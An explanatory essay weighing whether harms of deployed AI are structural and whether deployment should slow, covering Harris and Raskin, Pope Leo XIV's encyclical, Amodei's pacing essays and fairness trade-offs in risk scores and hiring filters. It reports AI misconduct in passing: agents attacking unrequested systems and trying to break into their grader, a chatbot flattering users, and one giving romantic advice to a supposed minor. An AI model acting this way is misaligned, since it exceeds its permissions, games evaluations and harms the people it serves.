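# Are the harms of deployed AI structural, and should deployment slow down?

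## The argument for slower deployment and who makes it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write, answer questions and carry out computer tasks have come into general use within a few years. Some critics argue that these systems already do serious harm, that better engineering will remove only part of it, and that companies and public bodies should deploy them more slowly until law and custom have settled who is responsible for the damage. Two campaigners against the harms of social media made this argument in 2023, and Pope Leo XIV made a more guarded version in 2026. Readers easily confuse it with a better publicised proposal from the head of an AI company, which concerns how fast developers make their models more capable.

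### From training to everyday use

Most of these systems rest on a language model, a program that computes how probable each possible next word (or piece of a word) is in a given text. To write, the program picks one of the probable continuations, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts nearly all the probability on "Paris". The program learns these probabilities from text rather than from rules written by hand. In a 2023 talk transcribed by The Singju Post, the technologist Aza Raskin described the core of this training to a lay audience: the developer takes text from the internet, removes some of the words and has the program predict them. After each guess, an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right word a little more probable. The same method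 works on images, sound and computer code once a developer has cut them into pieces, so one kind of model now handles all of them.

After this process, a model only continues text. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers, and test it. All of this is development. Release comes next, when the company offers the model through an app or an interface that other firms' software can call, or publishes the weights so that anyone can run it. Adoption begins when someone puts the model to work in a product, workplace or public service. Increasingly, people adopt models as agents, which take steps of their own, such as sending email or changing files. Deployment includes both release and adoption. A developer's staff may also use a model that nobody outside the company can access, which is called internal use.

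Different people control these stages. A handful of companies decide what to develop and release, while adoption depends on millions of decisions by employers, schools, agencies and individuals. Some stages are also easier to reverse than others. A hospital can switch off a system, but no one can recall a model's weights once they are public. Raskin told his audience that Facebook had offered a model to researchers who filled in a perfunctory form, and that it leaked onto the open internet within days.

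Adoption has been very fast compared with earlier consumer technology. Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users and Instagram two and a half, according to the same talk, and OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT took two months. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and Alphabet said a month later that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. The two figures cover different periods and many of the same people, so they shouldn't be added together. They also don't measure other important aspects of the pace of deployment, including the range of uses and how much a system may do without asking.

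### The five premises

Set out step by step, the argument for slower deployment runs as follows.

1. AI systems already in use cause serious harm.
2. Technical fixes, meaning changes to the model or the software around it, cannot repair an important part of that harm.
3. The norms, laws and institutions that assign responsibility develop more slowly than deployment.
4. Slower deployment would give those institutions time, and they would use it.
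5. What society gains in this way exceeds the cost of delay, that is, the benefits lost because useful systems arrive later.

Therefore deployment should slow down.

Premise 1 alone supports fixing deployed AI while people keep using it, which is the ordinary response to products that cause serious harm. According to premise 2, that response won't work for "an important part" of the harm, which critics call structural because it would persist after every available technical fix. The argument can therefore hold even if engineers fix much of the rest. But premises 1 and 2 together still do not justify delay. If a harm is permanent, one might ban the use, tax it, compensate the victims or accept the harm, but waiting a year would change nothing. Only premise 3 makes timing relevant, by claiming that something outside the technology is coming but is late.

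Premise 4 claims that a legislature would have two more years and that it would use them. Advocates tend to defend the first claim, which is arithmetic, but the second is a prediction about politics, and a doubtful one in some countries. Premise 5 is a comparison, so its truth probably varies from use to use. Delaying a tool that finds tumours by a month has quite different consequences from delaying one that writes advertisements. Somebody could therefore accept the first four premises and still reject the conclusion for most uses of AI. Even if the conclusion follows, it leaves open who should slow deployment and by how much.

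### "The AI Dilemma"

The best-known early statement of this argument comes from Raskin and Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google. They founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns on technology's effects on its users. Harris recalled in a later interview, also transcribed by The Singju Post, that in January 2023 the two interviewed about a hundred leading people in AI. They turned the interviews into a talk, "The AI Dilemma", and gave it in New York, Washington and San Francisco.

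The talk rests on three rules of technology. First, whoever invents a new technology uncovers a new class of responsibilities. Second, a technology that confers power starts a race. Third, if the racers do not coordinate, the race ends in tragedy, because none of them can stop it alone. Raskin illustrates the first rule with privacy. Nobody needed a legal right to it until mass-produced cameras came onto the market, and then the lawyer Louis Brandeis had to work one out almost from scratch. Premise 3 follows fairly directly. Lawmakers can hardly write a rule against a wrong before anyone has noticed that it is possible, so some lag is unavoidable, and a product that spreads quickly reaches more people during that lag.

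The rule about races bears on premise 2. Harris and Raskin regard social media as society's first contact with AI, since simple AI systems chose what each user saw, and they trace its problems to the companies' race for attention. Tackling addiction, disinformation and mental health one at a time is, in Raskin's phrase, "playing whack-a-mole". On this account, engineers can fix each fault, but the race will produce another. This is an argument by analogy, though, and companies that sell chatbot subscriptions do not have quite the same incentives as companies that sell advertising in a feed.

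The talk adds to the premises an idea that Harris and Raskin call entanglement. Once children's friendships, newspapers and election campaigns depended on social media, governments found it very hard to regulate, and the speakers wanted to act on language models before the same thing happened. If they are right, slowing deployment is more useful the earlier it happens. The easiest time to slow language models would then have passed somewhere on the way to a billion users, although it may still lie ahead for newer uses, such as agents that spend money.

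They asked only to "selectively slow down the public deployment" of large language models, and said explicitly that they did not want to stop AI research or development. They compared AI to aircraft and medicines, which manufacturers must test before the public uses them. They wanted developers to have to show that a system is safe, whereas the public now has to show that it is dangerous. They also relayed two suggestions: that companies should know who they give a model to, and that they should pay for the damage their models cause, as parents pay for what a child breaks in a supermarket.

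The evidence for this argument is uneven. The most striking evidence for premise 1 is a set of screenshots in which Raskin posed as a thirteen-year-old about to go on a trip with a much older man met online, and Snapchat's chatbot answered warmly and offered romantic advice. The screenshots show that such a failure can happen but not how often, and it looks like one that a technical fix could at least reduce. The speakers said they heard the recommendation to slow deployment "from everybody", but it came from AI safety experts they had telephoned, and that field tends to attract people who are already worried about AI. The speakers also rely on a survey in which half of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction from uncontrolled AI at 10 percent or more, yet they say that runaway AI is not their subject, and their case for slower deployment does not depend on it.

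They say little about premise 5. They grant that AI will bring medical discoveries and other real benefits, and they hold that the dangers undermine those benefits, but they do not weigh one against the other. They answered the worry about losing to China by arguing that reckless deployment weakens a democracy from within, and that Chinese authorities were themselves keeping such models from the public. The second point is weaker now, because Chinese companies have since published strong models for anyone to download.

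Harris has continued to argue for slower deployment. In a television interview a few months after ChatGPT appeared, posted on a discussion forum as *Video Link*, he said that "the race to deploy becomes the race to recklessness", because companies cannot deploy that quickly and get it right. While promoting a film about AI on the podcast Talk Easy, he complained that companies deploy it "under the maximum incentive to cut corners on safety".

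### *Magnifica Humanitas*

Pope Leo XIV signed his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), on 15 May 2026, and the Vatican presented it ten days later (Omnes, *«Magnifica humanitas». Full text of the first encyclical of Leo XIV*, 2026). An encyclical is a letter from a pope to the Church and often to the world, and is among the highest forms of papal document (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Leo deliberately signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on industrial labour, from which modern Catholic social teaching descends. The new letter treats AI as the start of a revolution in mental work comparable to the industrial revolution.

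Leo's text is about 42,300 words long, and most of it is not about speed. The Week's *AI* (2026), a digest of the press reaction, lists among his complaints that AI feeds unemployment, that people are handing it lethal or irreversible decisions, and that its ready-made answers can weaken personal judgment. Leo also thinks the technology could serve growth and justice if governments and institutions help. He traces the trouble to people, writing that technology is "never neutral" because those who invent, fund, regulate and use it all shape it. That comes close to premise 2, since adjusting a model doesn't change who funds it or what they want from it.

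Leo discusses pace in paragraphs 105 to 107 and 110 of the letter, which Omnes prints in full. He presents slower adoption as something that can, "at times", be a form of responsible care. Employers, schools, hospitals and governments control adoption as much as technology companies do, so a bishop who runs a hospital network could act on the advice without any new law. Because Leo says "at times", he needs premise 5 to hold only for some uses, which makes his version much easier to defend than a call to slow everything. But the qualifier also makes the advice vague. It doesn't tell the head of a hospital when to slow down, and an institution that never does can claim that its own case was different.

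Leo also raises pace when he writes about work in the letter, objecting that AI often makes workers adapt to "the speed and demands of machines". This objection is to the pace of work within a job, so slower adoption would delay the problem but not solve it.

Four months later, when technology executives began to speak of slowing down, Wysocki (2026) pointed out in *What Pope Leo has said about an ‘A.I. pause’* that Leo had been using the language of a pause long before they did. Leo and the executives use some of the same words, but their proposals differ a good deal.

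### Amodei's proposal concerns development

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models' capabilities (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and had tried to break into the program that was grading them. The incident caused little damage, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could cause a great deal.

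His plan had three steps: have outside evaluators work inside each leading company with employee-like access, establish common standards and limits on pace among companies in democratic countries, and try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. He said explicitly that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

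Much of the press blurred the distinction between slowing AI development and slowing its release. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, wrote that Amodei wanted companies to slow their "rollout" of increasingly powerful tools, which describes release. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, correctly described a slowdown in development.

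In the second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced models generally. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that Anthropic had put off the main training run of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and moved more than a hundred staff to safety work. The company also adopted a 14-day waiting period before a new model may help improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, noted that this is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law, and that Anthropic's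 shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that investors saw the delay as a heavy sacrifice.

Amodei and the critics of deployment agree on premise 3. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had already compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He and the critics disagree about what the extra time is for. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could answer the question "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of that period were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. Now, he says, an extra year or two would let researchers make models safer. He adds that it would also leave room for public deliberation, but he puts the engineering first and believes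 that AI can be built safely. Those who accept premise 2 want time because they think technical fixes will fall short. For them, slowing down already made sense in 2023, since courts and parliaments do not need a powerful model to work out who should be liable for a bad decision.

### The same delay at three different points

Much depends on where a delay falls. Suppose a welfare agency plans to use a language model to draft decisions on benefit claims. The agency handles 100,000 claims a month, the model gets 2% of them wrong, and it is unclear whom a wronged claimant should turn to.

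The first case is a six-week slowdown in development, like Anthropic's. The agency still deploys the model already on the market and makes 2,000 wrong decisions a month, as it would have without the slowdown. If the next model would have halved the error rate, the delay causes about 1,400 additional wrong decisions over the six weeks. A 14-day limit on internal use does not affect the agency.

Slowing release does address this harm. If the developer holds the model back for six months, the agency cannot use it, and the model does not cause 12,000 wrong decisions, though clerks make errors too. But the delay also withholds the model from translators, programmers and doctors, whose uses may have been harmless or beneficial. And the agency may buy a model from a competitor instead.

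Another option is to leave the model on sale but slow its adoption. The agency begins with one office that handles 5,000 claims a month. That office makes 100 wrong decisions a month, few enough for staff to examine each one, and the agency can use the time to name an official who must explain and correct them. Everybody else keeps the model, so this is clearly the option of the three that settles responsibility with the least disruption. However, it doesn't stop a criminal from using the released model to write malicious software, or a laboratory from losing control of a large group of AI agents before any release. Only a limit on development or internal use can address the second danger, so the measure Amodei chose suits the harm he fears, as does Leo's.

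### Critics who want more than a slower pace

Technology leaders have objected that slowing down goes too far, but others think it does not go nearly far enough. The Catholic writer Matthew Walther, in a New York Times essay published the day after the encyclical was presented, wanted the Pope to go to war against AI. *Eh?* (2026), a blog post that reprints long extracts from the essay, quotes him calling Leo's emphasis on ethical use "a nonstarter" for anyone who regards the rise of AI as "unambiguously evil". Leo opens with the Tower of Babel, which he reads as a lesson about building in the wrong way; Walther answers that the lesson is "Don't build it!" He was also unhappy that Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah took part in the presentation, and asked readers to imagine Leo XIII inviting the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller to hear him on the dignity of labour.

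Walther does not demand a ban. He expects little from encyclicals or sterner church discipline, and hopes for a Christian cultural movement, centred on the Mass, that keeps alive habits of craftsmanship, study and contemplation. Newser's *Op-Ed* (2026) summarises this as the Church quietly modelling older practices. He disagrees with the argument for slower deployment, and with premise 4 in particular, because he thinks laws and institutions could not make the technology acceptable even if they caught up with it. His example is medicine, which he thinks AI helps to turn from a humane profession into an algorithmic service in the name of "access". In his view, a hospital that introduced such a service gradually, with a clear line of responsibility, would do the same wrong more slowly. The extracts give readers who do not share his starting point little reason to adopt it, since he asserts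 that AI is evil more than he argues for it.

Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* makes a more secular complaint. It criticizes the encyclical as vague about mass unemployment, for which Leo offers retraining and unspecified new taxes, and for not discussing artificial general intelligence, a system that can do whatever a person can, which the companies say they aim to build. If they come close, advising institutions to adopt AI carefully, one at a time, may not be enough.

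The economist Daron Acemoglu raises a different difficulty in Social Europe's *The Pope Should Have Gone Further on AI* (2026). He welcomes the Pope's letter but thinks it should also have asked what AI should be designed to do. He argues that the industry aims to imitate human abilities and so replace workers, when it could build tools that extend what an electrician, a nurse or a teacher can do. Acemoglu believes that four decades of digital automation have already concentrated the gains at the top. He asks for antitrust action, public investment in AI that extends workers' abilities, regulation of surveillance and autonomous weapons, and rights for workers and citizens over their data, but not for slower deployment. If he is right about design, adopting labour-replacing AI more slowly would only delay the same outcome, unless somebody uses the extra time to change what the companies build.

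## What makes a harm structural

Acemoglu blames what the industry chooses to build, Leo blames the people who fund and use it, and Harris and Raskin blame a race between companies. All of them think adjusting the model would leave the cause in place. Critics who think this often call the harm structural, but the word covers at least four causes, which differ in whether anyone can remove them and whether more time would help.

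### Four causes

Some harms come from the basic design of language models. A language model produces probable text, and a probable sentence can be false. It also receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, so it can follow a stranger's sentence as if it were an instruction. Developers can make both problems rarer, but they may be unable to eliminate them as long as they build models this way.

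A mathematical trade-off is a stricter obstacle. Sometimes no system, however well engineered, can do both things people want from it, so they can only choose between them.

Incentives can make a harm structural when a fix exists but someone has a reason not to make it. A company may know how to make a product safer but choose not to, because the safer version would be slower, less pleasant to use or late to market.

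The last cause is social institutions. A model can do just what its developer intended and still cause harm because of the laws, habits and inequalities around it. *AI and Structural Injustice*, by the philosophers Himmelreich and Lim, describes an algorithm that American hospitals used to select patients with complex needs for extra care. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White ones, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. Himmelreich and Lim suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including distance from hospitals, distrust of doctors and stereotypes among medical staff, none of which the software's engineers could change.

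Having the algorithm predict health instead of cost, however, could have repaired it. Black patients would still have lived further from hospitals, but more of the extra care would have gone to those who needed it. A harm with deep social causes can therefore have a simple technical fix. Himmelreich and Lim reasonably call this injustice structural because social structure best explains it, but premise 2 concerns only harms that a technical fix cannot repair.

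### Accident, misuse and structure

In 2019, analysts mostly sorted AI risks into accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended, and misuse, where somebody uses it for bad ends. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm and suggest that one agent could have prevented it, such as an engineer by taking more care or a criminal by behaving differently. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) added a third category, structure, for situations in which changing one agent's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

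One historical example of structural harm is the European railways before the First World War, which worked as designed and which nobody misused. According to one prominent interpretation, their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise either quickly and completely or not at all, which helped start and widen the war.

Structure in this sense includes incentives and institutions but leaves out the other two causes. Falsehoods that a model states because of how it works would count as accidents, and a mathematical trade-off doesn't fit under any of the three headings. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention accidental algorithmic bias as a risk suitable for a single company or country to tackle, while Himmelreich and Lim use a biased algorithm as their leading example of structural injustice. Two people can agree on all the facts of such a case and still disagree about whether it is structural.

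These labels also affect who gets the blame. In a comment on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them, but he took "structural" to imply that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. If other people hear the word the same way, a critic who calls a harm structural may be clearing the company of blame.

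In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2005) wrote that structural injustice exists when many actions within institutions together put large categories of people under a systematic threat of domination or deprivation, while giving others power or plenty. It can arise even when most of the people involved follow accepted rules and pursue ordinary goals. Her main example is the clothing trade. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes through an importer, who passed its specifications to an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a contractor, who organised many small factories and people sewing at home. The small subcontractors were often close to insolvency, so one that raised wages alone might well have lost the order. Young argued that everybody who contributes to such a process has a duty to work with others to change it, even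 if they are not to blame in the way that a wrongdoer is.

Young's definition of "structural" is narrower than the ordinary one. The harm has to fall on a category of people, and the arrangement that causes it has to benefit others. A chatbot that invents a book title for anyone who asks has a design defect, but that defect is not a structural injustice by her definition.

### The case for the technological fix

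*Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018) reports that Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, coined the phrase "technological fix" in 1965 as a recommendation. Critics often use it as an insult. *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (Weinberg, 1966) argues that solving a social problem requires persuading a great many people to behave differently, which is hard, while solving a technical problem involves far fewer decisions. In one example, taken from the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, a safer car reduces traffic deaths faster, and probably more surely, than a campaign for careful driving, even though people still drive drunk. Another example is the contraceptive coil, which requires one decision, while the pill requires one every day.

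Weinberg conceded that technological fixes tend to be incomplete and unstable, and to replace one social problem with another. His own examples support this, since he regarded the hydrogen bomb as the nearest thing to a quick fix for war. He also accepted that technology would never replace social reform, but he thought it could make hard problems less hard and "buy time" for society to change without violence.

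Advocates of slower deployment also want to give legislatures more time to act, by holding the technology back. Slower deployment and partial fixes are compatible. If a developer halves the rate at which a system harms people, half as many people will be harmed during the three years a legislature might take to act. A partial fix therefore weakens the case for delay, even when it doesn't address the cause of the harm.

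The law professors Hartzog, Richards and colleagues, in *Against AI Half Measures*, think partial fixes can themselves be dangerous. They call work on reducing bias vital, but argue that a system that works equally well for every community can still serve to dominate, manipulate and discriminate. For instance, a camera system that recognises all faces equally accurately is more useful to an employer who wants to watch every worker. They also fear that such improvements make lawmakers think they have done enough. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, similarly argues that audits and risk assessments don't address AI's "structural harms", namely the extraction of data and the exploitation of labour. He compares them to the Truman administration's promise to protect Black Americans from mob violence. According to the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, that promise ended up modernising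 the police instead of challenging their power.

This objection seems right about surveillance, where the harm can grow as the system improves, but it is weaker for a tool whose harm consists of its mistakes. It also supports the remedies Hartzog and colleagues want, rather than delay: duties of loyalty and care, rules on design and, for the most dangerous systems, outright bans.

### A working test

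Because "structural" has so many meanings, it is more useful to ask what the smallest change is that would stop each harm, and who could make that change. This test comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's interest in whether a single agent could make a difference, but it also covers the two causes their scheme leaves out.

If a developer could stop the harm by changing the model or the software around it, premise 2 is false for that harm. If the developer could stop it only by giving up revenue or losing ground to a competitor, the obstacle is an incentive, and a regulator, court or large customer may be able to remove it. Other changes are up to a legislature, a profession or a health system. Sometimes nobody can make the change, so people have to either choose which harm to accept or stop using the system for that purpose.

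A fault that engineers have not yet fixed may still be fixable. Their failure so far is some evidence that they will keep failing, but only an argument for why every attempt must fail can show that the fault cannot be fixed. If the fault is fixable, a pause in deployment gives engineers time to work on it, so there is a case for delay that does not depend on institutions. Waiting for engineers is pointless if the fault is unfixable, and then only a change in the law or in how the system is used can help.

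The second confusion is treating a risk that can't be eliminated as one that can't be made acceptable. No manufacturer can promise that a car's brakes will never fail, but people buy cars anyway because brakes fail rarely and inspectors check them. Likewise, even if an AI system will always make some errors, whether the risk is too high depends on how often they occur, how bad they are, who suffers them and what would happen without the system.

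Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a case that is useful for applying the test. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone, and commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

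The smallest change that would have prevented this one crash was switching the brake back on, which Uber's engineers could have done. By this test, the harm was not structural. But preventing similar crashes requires dealing with the pressure that made switching off the brake attractive, and a few careful engineers might not be enough. A regulator could forbid tests without a working emergency brake. A more accurate brake, a technical fix of the kind Weinberg had in mind, would also help because engineers would have less reason to disable it. The test gives different results for a single event and for a pattern of events, so anyone who calls a harm structural should specify which they mean.

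Suppose a chatbot praises a user's hopeless business plan because people gave higher ratings to agreeable answers during its training. The developer can fix this by changing how it collects and uses the ratings. But if users return more often to a chatbot that flatters them, the fix costs the company money, and the company may make only as much of the change as it can afford. The cause of the harm is then the company's incentive rather than the model, and the person able to stop it may be a regulator or an executive instead of an engineer.

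The hiring filter is a program that scores or rejects job applications. Its problem comes partly from a proven mathematical conflict and partly from faults that developers have shown they can reduce.

### When measures of fairness conflict

The conflict came to light in a dispute over COMPAS, a program that courts in parts of the United States use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as White people to have been labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the label meant the same for everybody, since Black and White defendants who received it reoffended at about the same rate. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both claims could be correct, and that a tool that met Northpointe's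 standard would generally have to fail ProPublica's.

Her proof uses four quantities, which one can calculate separately for each group:

- The base rate, p, is the share of the group that reoffends.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of people with a high-risk label who do reoffend.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of people who do not reoffend but get the high-risk label anyway.
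- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of people who reoffend but get a low-risk label.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly labels pN × (1 − FNR) of them as high-risk. For every correct label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, simply because PPV is the share of labels that are right. Multiplying the two gives the number of people with a wrong high-risk label, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

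FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose Groups A and B each have 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 20%, and a tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both. The formula gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, for Group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%, for Group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, with a high-risk label | 400 | 160 |
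| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, with a high-risk label | 100 | 40 |
| Share of high-risk labels that are right | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

A high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet people in Group A who don't reoffend are four times as likely to be wrongly labeled high-risk as those in Group B. This follows from the groups' different base rates of reoffending, even if nobody programs prejudice into the tool.

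A court could insist on equal false positive rates, but bringing Group A's rate down to 5% while keeping the labels 80% reliable would mean missing 400 of the group's 500 reoffenders instead of 100. The court could instead give up equal reliability. If both groups had false positive and false negative rates of 20%, a high-risk label would be right 80% of the time in Group A but only 50% of the time in Group B. Chouldechova thinks giving up equal reliability may be the better choice in at least some cases. One way to do it is to set a different cut-off for each group, but many people would also call it unfair to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group.

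*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a related result for tools that give a probability instead of a label. It set three conditions. Scores should be calibrated within each group, so that among people with a score of 30%, about 30% reoffend. The average score of people who reoffend should be the same in both groups, and so should the average for people who do not.

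These three conditions can all hold only when the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly who will reoffend. If scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate, p. Let x be the average score of those who reoffend and y the average score of those who do not. Then px + (1 − p)y = p, so y/(1 − x) = p/(1 − p) unless x is 1. The last two conditions make x and y the same in both groups, so p must also be the same. The exception is when x is 1 and y is 0, which means prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only when base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

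No future model will avoid this, so it is the clearest case of a harm that "cannot be fixed". But the theorems show only that certain measures of fairness conflict when base rates differ, not that any particular disparity is unavoidable. In the data that Chouldechova analysed, on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black and 39% of White defendants reoffended. If COMPAS's labels had been equally reliable for both groups and it had missed the same share of reoffenders in each, the formula would have given a Black false positive rate about 1.6 times the White one. The actual ratio was closer to two, and the base rates do not explain the difference, which arose mainly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of White ones.

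Better prediction also makes the conflict less severe. If the tool in the example had a PPV of 0.95 and an FNR of 0.05, the false positive rates would be 5% and 1.25%. Group A's rate would still be four times Group B's, but the gap would have shrunk from 15 percentage points to under four. The disparity cannot reach zero here, and whether it has become acceptable depends on what happens to people who are wrongly labeled, since an extra visit from a social worker is very different from an extra year in prison.

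The base rates also need care, because courts record arrests or convictions rather than crimes, and the police never solve most property crimes. If the police catch offenders from one group more often than from another, as Chouldechova warns, the recorded base rates will differ even when behaviour does not, and fairness tests may be misleading. Institutions therefore partly determine how large the trade-off is, even though the trade-off itself is mathematical.

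Replacing the tool with a judge would not remove the conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues say their result holds for any method of assigning risk, including human decision-makers. The disparity is just harder to calculate for humans, because their decisions leave fewer figures. Chouldechova adds that statistical tools tend to be more accurate than professional judgment, and a less accurate judge faces a worse version of the same trade-off. A slower introduction could give a legislature or court time to decide openly which kind of fairness to compromise. If neither does, whoever sets the cut-off makes the choice, perhaps without realising it.

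### Bias in hiring filters

A hiring filter faces this conflict whenever the share of suitable applicants differs between groups. But most researchers who test language models on hiring look for a simpler fault, one that no theorem makes unavoidable. They submit résumés that are identical apart from the name, or a few other signs of race or sex, and check whether the model's answer changes.

The largest of the recent tests suggests that developers can change this kind of bias quickly. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gave fourteen models about 24,000 pairs of applications for real American job postings, with a typically White name on one and a typically Black name on the other, and asked whether each applicant should get a telephone interview. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, recommended interviews for applicants with White names 2.12 percentage points more often, slightly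 above the 1.6-point gap in an earlier field experiment with human recruiters at 108 large companies. Of the thirteen models from 2024 or later, four showed no clear gap and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3 points. Similarly, the oldest model favoured men and most of the newer ones favoured women.

Only one model in the test dates from 2023, so the test can't establish a trend for the whole industry. Still, it shows that models don't have to reproduce the prejudice in their training text. Gao and colleagues think the change probably came from the later stage of training, in which developers shape a model's behaviour, and that this stage overcorrected at first. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, shows no clear gap for race or sex. Human recruiters have changed much less. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 140 field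 studies in 30 countries, which found that racial discrimination in hiring was widespread and had changed little over time. On this evidence, discrimination by people looks more structural than discrimination by models.

But a bias that disappears in one test can appear in another. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025), models showed little bias in simple hiring tests when told not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With the instruction still in place, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Removing names did not solve the problem, because models responded to signs such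 as membership of an alumni network at a historically Black college. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias, because it justified their decisions in neutral terms.

Karvonen and Marks then tried to repair the models internally. As a model reads, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers recorded the average activations for descriptions of Black and of White people, and the difference between the averages gave them a direction along which the model's representation of race varies. While the model assessed a candidate, they shifted its activations along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups. They did the same for sex. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every case, and typically below one. On a general test of knowledge, two of the edited models lost less than half a percent, and others lost between 1% and 3.7%. This is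 one of the field's clearest examples of a successful technical fix, though small gaps remain.

Keita and colleagues found bias in salary estimates. They turned 2,484 anonymous résumés into male and female versions with the same work history, education and skills, and had five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, estimate a salary for each. Every model did this in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions got the higher average estimate, by between 0.98% and 2.82%. Much of this gap came from stereotyped wording that the researchers had added on purpose, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When both versions had the same wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models in the recruiter role, but in only one of four in the expert role. Llama and DeepSeek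 models, which Gao and colleagues had found more willing to interview women, also estimated higher pay for men, though the two studies may have used different versions of them. An employer who checks only who gets an interview could therefore miss a gap in pay.

How a model is asked to judge candidates also affects its judgments. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 kinds of job and found little or no bias from names, including Indian surnames associated with caste. It also found that numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than a simple pass or fail. When a model compared two candidates, the order of their résumés affected which one it chose. An applicant could therefore lose a job unfairly because of résumé order, and a check for racial bias would not detect it.

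On these results, bias between identical résumés counts as "not yet fixed". Developers have greatly reduced it, but they cannot yet promise that a model that passes one test will pass the next. Employers therefore have reason to test a filter on their own vacancies before relying on it, and to use it for only a few at first. They have less reason to keep filters out of hiring altogether, because the human recruiters who would do the work instead have a documented bias too.

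Applying the test also means identifying who could make the change, and in hiring several parties can each hold another responsible. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants accuse the software company Workday of discrimination through its screening tools. A federal judge refused to dismiss the claims in June 2026 (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). In November Workday asked the court not to let the applicants sue as a group. It described itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and pointed out that each customer switches the features on and configures them (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*). It also said there was no evidence that its AI had scored the applicants. More than 15,000 people have joined the part of the case that concerns age.

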